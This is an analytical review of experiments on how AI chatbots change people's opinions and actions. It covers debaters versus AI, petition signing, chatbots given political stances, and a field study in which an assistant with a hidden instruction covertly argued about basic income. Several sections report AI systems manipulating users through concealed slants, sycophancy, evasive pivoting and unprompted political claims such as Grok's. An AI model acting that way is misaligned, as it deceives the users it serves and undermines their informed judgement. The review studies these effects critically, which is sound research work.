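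In the same experiment, the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace in some conversations. The models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the average length matched the debaters'.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before a reply | Opinion change relative to unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
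| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The first gap is 6.0 points here because the table compares debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the figure of 4.6 pools the AI's results from three experiments. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

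This is stronger evidence than the correlation between strategies and claims. Chatbots that listen differ from chatbots that recite facts in many ways, any of which might explain why one persuades better. Here the researchers kept the kind of AI and its strategy the same and directly changed the feature they suspected. They also assigned participants at random, so the AI's loss of persuasiveness can't be due to a less persuadable audience. If the AI's lead had come from greater tact or a better choice of arguments, its short replies would probably have kept some of that lead.

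But the restriction changed several things at once. Replies became shorter and arrived later, and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants felt they had learned less and rated the arguments as weaker, both by about 12 points out of 100. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, by 6 or 7 points. An instant 300-word reply might persuade because it contains more reasons, because its length impresses the reader, or because it leaves less time to think of objections. To separate these explanations, researchers could delay the long replies, send the short ones instantly, or spread 12 claims over 300 words.

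Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness closely, and better than the number of words did. But it can't fully explain persuasiveness. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only about four or five claims per conversation, yet they persuaded people as well as the restricted AI did with 12. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or expressed them better.

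The debaters also had to type their arguments, though most of their training was presumably in speech. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start a reply while waiting for their partner's message. In a spoken debate, the AI would lose much of its speed advantage. Much the same team ran this study and the earlier one, with similar methods, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

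### Whether dense information is a delivery style

The number of claims in a conversation is part of its content. But if that number also acts as a peripheral cue, persuading people who don't weigh the claims themselves, then presenting many facts works much like a confident tone of voice.

The word "density" is slightly misleading here, because it refers to the number of claims in a whole conversation. The unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, with about two claims per hundred words. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words, with more than three claims per hundred, but was less persuasive. The unrestricted AI's advantage therefore came from the total amount of material, not from compressed writing.

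Some evidence suggests that participants treated claims as a cue rather than weighing their content. In the contest with human persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with opinion change. Participants were also hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false (the correlation was 0.05), so they evidently weren't checking the facts. But this doesn't prove that they ignored the content, because people can reason carefully from a false claim they believe, such as a wrong figure about heating bills.

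The same study gives some evidence that confident wording does not explain the AI's advantage. The researchers counted absolute words such as "completely", strengthening words such as "definitely", and hedges such as "perhaps". The AI used fewer of all three than the human persuaders did, and adjusting statistically for these differences did not reduce its lead. In the earlier quiz study, by contrast, absolute words partly accounted for a language model's advantage over people. The newer result makes it unlikely that these words produced the AI's lead over experts. But neither study randomly varied the wording, so confident phrasing could still make any given argument more persuasive.

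A direct test would vary the quality of the claims separately from their number, as Petty and colleagues varied the quality of eight arguments about examinations. If twenty weak claims about home insulation persuaded people as well as twenty strong ones, the number would be acting as a cue. If the weak ones had little effect, people would have to be responding to the content of the claims. The existing experiments support the conclusion that more claims usually persuade better, but they don't establish why.

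### How long the change lasts

The first experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* included a follow-up one month later. Depending on the set of conversations, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. A single written message had a smaller effect at first, but about half of it remained. After a month, the effect was 3.2 points for the conversation and 3.0 for the message, so the conversation's initial advantage of nearly three points had almost disappeared. The estimates are imprecise, and a difference of a point or two could remain.

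*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a follow-up five to ten months later, in which 2,782 participants rated the policy proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead was still detectable, but only 1.5 points.

Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months, since few people would remember what answer seemed to be expected. A later survey can't show what caused the 11 points that disappeared. Some people may have changed their minds and then drifted back as they forgot the arguments or heard different ones, while others may have only adjusted their answers on the day without changing their minds.

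The AI kept 14 percent of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5 percent. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions formed through careful thought will last longer. If the AI had merely overwhelmed people with facts, its effect might have faded faster than that of the humans, whose slower messages gave people more time to think. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that the facts were only a cue, but the evidence is mild because the human figure is uncertain enough that the two shares could be equal.

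### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same methods change what people do. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked for about seven minutes with an AI that asked them to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

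The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus payment. The effects on opinion were modest by comparison. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

Information about the issue was effective at changing opinions but was the weakest way to get signatures. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a variety of other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount in both cases. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, while asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. A chatbot that could combine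 all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Information alone still produced about two-thirds of that increase, so facts do lead people to act.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. The coefficients were 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. Feeling one had learned a lot was strongly correlated with opinion change in both experiments (0.87 and 0.85) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16), which is a better reason to doubt that the two effects go together.

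The kind of information may matter too. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an AI gave people concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The experiment didn't compare strategies for the AI, so it can't show that these facts worked better than another appeal would have. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on participants' donations.

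In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among people who had. A chatbot that agrees with its user may therefore have more influence than opinion scales show, because it can persuade supporters to act.

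## Chatbots that hold a view but are not told to persuade

In most experiments so far, researchers told a chatbot to argue for a position. People who ask an assistant about a law or a strike usually want information, but the answer can still favor one side. This may be because of the model's training, or because a company or government set a stance in the system prompt. Chatbots that favor a side without being told to persuade also change opinions, sometimes about as much as chatbots that are told to.

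### A spoken conversation about feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues asked 616 adults in the United Kingdom to place their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). About three quarters then talked aloud with GPT-4o for around ten minutes. It had a cheerful synthetic voice, and participants could interrupt it.

The system prompts were short and did not mention persuasion. One told the model only that its partner wanted to discuss whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Two others added that the model supported one of these positions, followed by "We would like you to maintain your stance, if tenable." The control group recorded a short account of their own views instead of talking with the model.

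| Group | People | Average change | Effect relative to control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" chatbot | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 | −1.29 to −0.64 |
| Chatbot with no assigned stance | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 | −0.66 to −0.09 |
| "Too far" chatbot | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 | 0.14 to 0.62 |
| Control | 164 | −0.22 | | |

The effects come from a regression and apply to someone who starts at the midpoint, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the average changes. One point on this scale equals 10 percentage points, so the "not far enough" chatbot moved people by 9.6 percentage points. In the large British experiments on political persuasion, chatbots told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 percentage points. The studies differ too much for a close comparison, but a chatbot that is given a position may argue for it with little further instruction.

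The chatbot with no assigned stance is the most relevant to ordinary use, and it moved people towards answering "not far enough". Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to the model's own leaning. But the control group also moved in that direction after speaking only briefly, so ten minutes of discussion might have moved people further whatever the chatbot's leaning. Participants may also have wanted to sound supportive of women's equality, especially as the final question reminded them of the conversation.

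The result for the "too far" chatbot depends heavily on the control group. People who talked to the chatbot moved by only 0.18 points, which is barely distinguishable from no change (interval about −0.01 to 0.37). The rest of the measured effect comes from the control group moving in the opposite direction.

Relative to the control group, the "not far enough" chatbot was two and a half times as persuasive as the "too far" one. But this asymmetry disappears if the chatbot with no assigned stance is the baseline:

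- The instruction to support "not far enough" added −0.96 − (−0.37) = −0.59 points.
- The instruction to support "too far" added 0.38 − (−0.37) = +0.75 points.

Each instruction therefore moved people by a similar amount from where an ordinary conversation with GPT-4o would have left them. The control group is the right baseline for measuring how far a conversation moves someone, but the chatbot with no assigned stance is the better baseline for measuring how much a company could change users' opinions by assigning one.

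The "not far enough" chatbot had the most effect on people who disagreed with it. In the regression, its estimated effect was a shift of 1.7 points for someone who started at 8 and 0.2 points for someone who started at 2. This pattern was weaker for the chatbot with no assigned stance, and was no longer significant in a statistical model designed for scales with fixed ends. The effect of the "too far" chatbot did not differ significantly with people's starting opinions.

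Regression to the mean is a smaller worry here than in the experiment by Eder and colleagues, because control participants showed no drift towards the middle, although recording their views may have hidden some.

Dropout is another possible problem. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 are missing from the final sample. Most of these people never had a conversation, often because of technical trouble. The difference in dropout between groups was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.064), so the groups may have been slightly less similar at the end than at the start.

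### How the chatbot argued each side

Frantzi and colleagues also examined how the chatbot argued. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read all 452 transcripts and record whether the chatbot used each of six techniques:

- **Evidence:** it introduced facts, statistics or examples that the user hadn't mentioned.
- **Hedging:** it used cautious or softened language.
- **Pivoting:** it avoided a point by moving to a related subject, for instance by answering a remark about women's pay with one about boys' results at school.
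- **Validation:** it praised the user's insight enthusiastically.
- **Leading questions:** it asked questions that took a claim for granted.
- **Reframing:** it recast the user's point in different terms.

Gemini also recorded whether the chatbot responded to the reasons the user gave at the start, and whether it was sycophantic. A chatbot counted as sycophantic if it showed at least two signs from a list, such as praising the user five or more times, dropping challenges when the user resisted, or often avoiding difficult arguments. By this definition, a chatbot can disagree with the user and still be sycophantic.

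| Share of conversations | No assigned stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Hedging | 56% | 66% | 89% |
| Pivoting | 27% | 21% | 55% |
| Responded to the user's initial reasons | 74% | 85% | 52% |
| Sycophancy | 98% | 87% | 87% |

The "too far" chatbot was more evasive than the "not far enough" chatbot, particularly with people who disagreed with it. It responded to the initial reasons of 92 percent of users who shared its position but only 25 percent of those who didn't. For the "not far enough" chatbot, the figures were 95 and 83 percent. The two chatbots differed less in how often they offered evidence. Even the "too far" chatbot usually offered some, and a conversation with one statistic counted the same as one with ten.

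An exploratory analysis also showed that the "too far" conversations drifted steadily away in meaning from their opening exchanges, while the others stayed closer to theirs. The estimates were imprecise late in the conversations.

To check Gemini's coding, one researcher coded 57 transcripts by hand, using 38 to refine the instructions and the other 19 as a test. Gemini agreed with this researcher on 92 percent of the test judgements and with a second coder on 90 percent. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every transcript gets the same code, as happened with the code for evidence. The first researcher found evidence in 17 of the 19 test transcripts and Gemini found it in 18, including both of those where the researcher found none. Their agreement on evidence was slightly lower than expected by chance.

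The test was also a weak check on pivoting, which Gemini found in only one of the 19 test transcripts but in about a third of the full set. Random errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 25 and 83 percent, but a systematic error could contribute to it. Gemini had access to which side the chatbot was defending, so it may have labelled the same behaviour differently on each side.

Frantzi and colleagues also found that validation, evidence and reframing tended to occur together in the "not far enough" conversations, which they describe as coherent argument. That finding may rest on two conversations. Evidence and reframing each appeared in about 98 percent of the 151 transcripts, so each was missing from about three. If two transcripts lacked both, the correlation between evidence and reframing would be 0.66, the figure reported in the paper.

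### Sycophancy and how people felt

On scales from 0 to 10, participants whose chatbot was sycophantic rated its arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs, their feelings 1.90 points more positive and the conversation 1.70 points more persuasive. But sycophancy did not predict opinion change.

The estimated effect of sycophancy was −0.05 points, with an interval from about −0.54 to 0.44. This is fairly weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't persuade. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it, so the estimate is imprecise, and the interval includes an effect as large as the one the chatbot had with no assigned stance.

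The estimate could also miss an effect of sycophancy if it made both chatbots more persuasive. That would lower scores on the feminism scale among people who talked to the "not far enough" chatbot and raise them among people who talked to the "too far" chatbot. The two groups had 19 and 18 conversations without sycophancy, so effects of equal size would nearly cancel out.

The researchers tested whether sycophancy strengthened people's existing opinions. They found no sign that it did, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. This fits the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which one-sided facts hardened opinions the most and praise mainly made conversations more enjoyable.

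Sycophancy may also hide disagreement. Of the 452 people who talked to GPT-4o, 63 percent said it had supported their view and only 18 percent said it had opposed it, although 288 of them had a chatbot that took a fixed side regardless of their opinion. Kim and colleagues used partisan chatbots that agreed or disagreed with participants, and found that most people reported the chatbot's position correctly. Participants found disagreement harder to recognise than agreement, and the researchers suggest that the chatbots' respectful tone made it less obvious.

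People rated the three versions of GPT-4o about equally persuasive, even though they had different effects on opinions and argued in different ways. Frantzi and colleagues call this a "conversational poker face", because the chatbot stays just as friendly when its arguments become weaker.

### The model's leaning or the topic's arguments

The chatbot may have argued better for "not far enough" because its training made it lean that way. Other studies have found similar leanings. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that models tested around that year's German federal election gave left-leaning answers, and that newer models were more likely to express political bias. Whether a model came from China or elsewhere made no significant difference.

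A model's leaning can also affect what it leaves out. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares news articles with summaries written by AI tools in web browsers. The summaries were less partisan overall, but they toned down support for Republicans more often than criticism of them. Only 22.6 percent of 4,203 anti-Republican articles received a more neutral summary. Someone who read only the summaries would therefore see a slightly different balance of opinion from someone who read the articles. The comparison did not measure whether the summaries changed readers' opinions.

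The other explanation is that there are fewer good or widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. If so, even a chatbot with no political leaning would have trouble defending that position. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much less persuasive in arguing for conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this explanation out.

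The shift caused by the chatbot with no assigned stance doesn't show whether the model was biased, because an impartial model would also favour one side if that side had better arguments. The chatbot's evasiveness is similarly ambiguous. It may partly reflect the words "if tenable" in the prompt, which allowed the chatbot to retreat from a weak position.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by repeating the experiment with a model that leans the other way. If it argued fluently that feminism has gone too far but became evasive when defending "not far enough", the model's leaning would be the better explanation. Researchers could also ask committed people on each side to write their best arguments, and give every chatbot equally strong material. If the "too far" chatbot still avoided its opponents' reasons, a lack of arguments could not be the cause.

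### Political assistants with a hidden slant

A company could also give an assistant a political slant on purpose. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested such slants on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. They instructed GPT-3.5 to respond as a radical left Democrat, a radical right Republican or a neutral citizen. They also told the partisan versions to support or oppose the policy under discussion and to avoid words that would reveal their politics, but they didn't tell any version to persuade.

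In the first task, participants learned about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. They mostly used the chatbot like a search engine. In about 81 percent of first messages, they asked what the subject was. Only around 6 percent of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion.

Participants' opinions still shifted. Fisher and colleagues made eight comparisons between a slanted chatbot and the neutral one, covering both parties, both slants, and topics that liberals or conservatives usually support. Five showed a significant difference, always towards the chatbot's slant. For example, Republicans became less favourable to conservative policies after talking to the liberal chatbot, and Democrats became more favourable to them after talking to the conservative one.

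The liberal chatbot did not increase support for liberal policies beyond the neutral chatbot's level in either party. One reason may be that the neutral chatbot had already moved people in both parties in a liberal direction. As in the feminism experiment, it may have had a leaning of its own, or people may have liked the policies once they understood them. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations because no group learned about the policies without a chatbot.

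In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a budget, received the chatbot's advice, discussed it and submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved about 8 percent of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved about the same amount in the other direction. These figures compare first and final budgets, and some people would have revised theirs after any conversation. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the differences were significant only for education and veterans among these Democrats, and only for education and public safety among these Republicans.

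This advice was less subtle than the answers in the first task, because 48 percent of participants asked what the chatbot thought of their budget. The slanted chatbots' prompts also specified which two areas should get more money.

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the three versions used (*p* = 0.07), but the versions clearly differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasised. The conservative chatbot talked more about safety and the liberal one more about fairness. This is unsurprising, because the prompt told the conservative chatbot to support more money for public safety. Still, it suggests that an assistant can influence people through what it mentions, without unusual rhetoric.

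People who recognised that their chatbot was slanted changed their opinions by about as much as people who didn't. But they judged the slant after the conversation, and those who noticed it may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how much their opinions changed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* avoids this problem by assigning a warning at random. Among 2,144 participants, a warning that the chatbot was biased towards the other party made it less effective at correcting misconceptions. The effect was strong in four topic areas and close to zero in two.

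Even accurate summaries can influence opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues studied texts about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led American universities to create ethnic studies departments. According to *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), a press release about the study, 1,912 participants read summaries from GPT-4o or Wikipedia. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell explains that a chatbot's historical facts can change opinions even when they are accurate and nobody has asked it to persuade. He calls the effects modest, but thinks they could add up for people who use chatbots often. The study didn't test whether they add up, because participants read fixed texts once.

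### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

If chatbots can persuade without instructions, their ordinary answers may contain many of the techniques used in deliberate persuasion. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for these techniques in 6,000 simulated conversations. They turned 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, into questions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered these questions and the follow-up messages of a simulated user, who might vent, argue or ask for advice. In some conversations, the models had explicit instructions to persuade.

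When chatbots were not told to persuade, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies analysed contained at least one technique from a list of 40. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 percent of replies and framing, which presents information in a particular light, in 34.3 percent. Encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 19.6 percent overall. The way the simulated user responded made little difference.

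The nearly universal rate depends on a very broad definition of persuasion. Giving a reason counts as a logical appeal, so a chatbot that explains why the sky is blue may count as using a persuasive technique. Logical appeals were most common in the forum for simple explanations, at 82 percent. The audit didn't measure opinions, so it can't show whether any of these replies would have changed a reader's mind.

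Poungpeth and colleagues applied the same list of techniques to 372 popular human comments on the original posts. They found at least one technique in 63.4 percent of the comments, but a logical appeal in only 22.6 percent. People relied more than the models did on negative emotions and on their own or other non-experts' experience. The models' answers therefore looked more like impartial information, which may make any slant in them harder to notice. Part of the difference in how often techniques appeared may be due to length, because a long answer has more room for them than a short comment.

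The coding was also less reliable for some techniques than for others. Before the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to code the replies, two people coded 53 of them independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85 across all judgements but only 0.60 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that they often disagreed about the rarer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models in the audit, so it coded its own replies.

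### Why a transcript can't show what changed someone's mind

Frantzi and colleagues assigned the chatbot's stance at random, so if the coding is sound, the stance caused the differences between the groups in evidence, evasiveness and opinion change. But this doesn't show that evidence or evasiveness caused the opinion change, because the researchers didn't assign those, and the chatbot's behaviour also depended on what each user said.

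As an invented example, suppose hedging has no effect. Stubborn users' opinions move 0.2 points on average, and open-minded users' opinions move 1.0. Stubborn users object more, so the chatbot hedges with 70 of 100 stubborn users but only 30 of 100 open-minded users.

- Average change with hedging: (70 × 0.2 + 30 × 1.0) ÷ 100 = 0.44 points.
- Average change without hedging: (30 × 0.2 + 70 × 1.0) ÷ 100 = 0.76 points.

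The chatbot seems to lose 0.32 points when it hedges, but the whole difference comes from the users. The link between sycophancy and good feelings could arise in a similar way. Someone who enjoys the conversation and agrees with the chatbot gives it more chances to praise them and fewer to disagree, so Gemini would be more likely to code that conversation as sycophantic.

The same difficulty affects research on online debates between people. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" badge to anyone who persuades them. The researchers used language models to identify which of ten strategies each reply used. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn a delta. Replies that changed the subject, attacked the other person's assumptions or used logic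 and evidence were less likely to earn one.

The forum findings do not show that chatbots should concede more and cite less evidence. People may concede points mainly when they are already close to agreement, and cite evidence when the other person is resisting. The evidence category also includes analogies and any mention of data, whether or not the argument is good. In the British experiments that randomly assigned chatbots' strategies, telling chatbots to supply facts increased persuasion, while telling them to draw out the user's views first reduced it. Strategies may work differently for people on a forum than for chatbots, but the experiments are much better evidence of how a chatbot's strategy affects persuasion.

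The choice of categories also affects the results. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) scored posts and comments from the same collection of debates for nine social functions of language, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust and pointing out similarity. In that study, comments that earned a delta shared knowledge more often than other comments, whereas Freeborn and colleagues found that replies with logic and evidence did slightly worse. The two studies selected different discussions and used different statistical methods, so both results could be correct, but neither supports a simple rule about whether facts change minds.

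Dönmez and Falenska also had three older models, including GPT-3.5, write replies to the posts, with one chance to change the poster's view. Nearly all of these replies expressed trust, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Trust was the second least common of the nine functions among the human comments that had changed a poster's mind. Yet paid raters who compared the two kinds of reply judged the model's more likely to change the poster's view in 83 percent of cases. They preferred it to comments that had already changed the poster's view, and the posters themselves never saw the model's replies.

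## A field experiment on persuasion in ordinary use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot. Ordinary users pick their own topics, so a company that wanted to change their opinions would have to wait for the subject to come up or raise it uninvited. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a company could change opinions by waiting. For eight weeks, an everyday assistant secretly argued against its users' opinions on one economic policy whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Opinions moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the assistant's side. One conversation openly devoted to the same policy moved them 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far.

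Four in ten people in the covert group never came across the policy in their conversations. This explains only part of the gap, because those who did also changed their opinions very little.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search, file uploads and voice, much like ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to use the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get them used to it before any persuasion about the policy began. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

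They then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- **Control (1,106 people):** the ordinary assistant for eight weeks.
- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** the same assistant, with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions.
- **Overt persuasion (632 people):** the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then one conversation, inside the final survey, with a chatbot that argued against their opinion on basic income.

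In the covert group, the assistant argued against the person's prior opinion of basic income, or argued a randomly chosen side if the person was neutral. It was told to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, mention basic income in passing, and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. Someone who asked how to budget on an irregular income might get the usual advice, followed by a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would help in the bad months. A second AI model checked these remarks, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs in which they seemed forced.

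The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. American politicians rarely discuss it, so few people have firm views. It is also relevant to many everyday questions about work and money, and AI companies plausibly have an interest in it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

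During the eight weeks, participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

### How few people met the argument

After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income in conversations with only a third of the covert group. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to see a mention. They added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested conversations about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

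The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's 92,308 conversations. These mentions reached 65 percent of the people whose assistant argued for basic income and 56 percent of those whose assistant argued against it. Arguments in favour were easier to fit into a conversation, and arguments against often began by conceding the policy's benefits. Each person had roughly 65 conversations on average, so about 90 percent of people would have seen a mention if the mentions had been scattered at random. The mentions must have been concentrated among some users, presumably those who often talked about work or money.

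### What eight weeks and one conversation achieved

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, chatted briefly with a chatbot, and answered the questions again. The overt group's chatbot argued against their opinion, while everyone else's talked about autumn. The answers before this chat measure the covert effect, and the answers after it measure the overt effect.

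| Persuasion | Opinion change (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Points on the five-point scale | Shift in a yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert, eight weeks | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.05 | 1 percentage point |
| Overt, one conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 0.49 | 21 percentage points |

For the last column, the researchers counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in favour and any other answer as a vote against.

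The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers preregistered a one-sided test, which checks only for opinion change in the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building up.

A weak model can't explain this result. In a pre-launch test with 1,000 people, a single conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could choose instead.

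### Why lack of exposure is only part of the explanation

Suppose the hidden instruction had no effect on the 40 percent who never saw a mention of basic income. The whole average effect must then come from the other 60 percent:

effect per exposed person = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

This is about a sixth of the effect of the overt conversation. If exposed people had moved as far as people in the overt group, the covert group's average would have been 0.60 × 0.36 ≈ 0.22. Lack of exposure can therefore explain a fall from 0.36 to 0.22, but something else must explain the larger fall from 0.22 to 0.034.

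The division assumes that the instruction could change opinions only through the mentions being counted, an assumption statisticians call the exclusion restriction. It would fail if the instruction also tilted the assistant's answers about taxes or welfare that didn't mention basic income. Some of the 0.034 would then come from people counted as unexposed, and the effect of the mentions themselves would be even smaller.

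Velez and colleagues did a similar calculation with a stricter definition of exposure: the assistant had to have argued its assigned side, not just mentioned the policy. The hidden instruction raised the share of people with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations per exposed person. The interval runs from 0 to 0.136, so even its upper end is well below 0.36.

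One likely reason is that a passing remark is a weaker message than a whole argument. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. But the average exposed person had between three and four conversations that mentioned it, so over eight weeks they may have read about 200 words about it, nearly as many as the overt group read in one sitting. These counts leave out sentences that argue a point without naming the policy, which are probably more common in an overt conversation. Still, the difference may depend less on the number of words than on how people received them. In the overt conversation, people could object and get an answer, and each point could build on the last.

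The overt conversation also had the advantage of being measured sooner. The overt group gave their opinions straight after it, while people in the covert group might have last seen a remark about basic income weeks earlier. In the British experiments on political persuasion, only about 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect had faded as much, it would have been about 0.14, which is four times the covert effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how long the overt effect lasted.

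People who had an opening for a conversation about basic income within 24 hours of finishing the survey showed a larger covert effect, of 0.099 standard deviations. The effect was 0.059 for people with an opening in the previous seven days. This pattern fits an influence that fades, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the data. People with a recent opening may also discuss money more often, and so have seen more mentions of basic income in total.

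People in the overt group answered the same three questions just before and just after the chatbot's arguments, so some may have adjusted their answers to suit the researchers without being persuaded. This may explain part of the gap, because that pressure was much weaker in the covert group, which saw the arguments in ordinary conversations about other things.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who received more of the covert treatment changed their opinions more. To predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them, they replayed everyone's conversations from the first four weeks under the hidden instruction. The top third later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect on opinion was no larger in the top third. This is weak evidence that additional persuasive conversations had no effect, because if each one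 had an equal effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further, and by a rough calculation the margin of error for that comparison is about 0.09.

### Directing users to the topic

Another experiment on the same platform tested the effect of a hidden slant when users did discuss the subject. For about a week in July, before the work on basic income began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and to give the other half a balanced account.

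The one-sided assistant moved opinions 0.168 standard deviations further towards its position than the balanced one did. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers didn't register this experiment in advance, but it had 2,922 respondents at the first measurement and the initial effect is clear.

That initial effect is about five times as large as the covert effect on basic income. Participants still didn't know that the assistant had a position, so concealment doesn't prevent persuasion. The main difference is probably that the whole conversation was about the issue. But the assistant also had more forceful instructions, which were not to volunteer any harms and to steer web searches towards evidence of benefits. The change came mainly from two statements about harm, one of which was that scientists agree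 social media is bad for mental health. People may be more willing to revise their idea of what scientists think than their opinion of a policy.

### Grok and the cost of being conspicuous

A chatbot that raises a topic unprompted can reach far more people than one that waits for users to bring it up. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. Velez and colleagues, who open their paper with the episode, cite questions about baseball and sinus treatments.

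The episode shows that a chatbot in public use can push a political claim on people who haven't asked about it, but it isn't evidence that anyone believed the claim. People are likely to notice a remark about South Africa in an answer about sinuses, and those who do may distrust the chatbot or stop using it. In the field experiment, by contrast, the assistant's remarks fitted the conversation, but there were few chances to make them.

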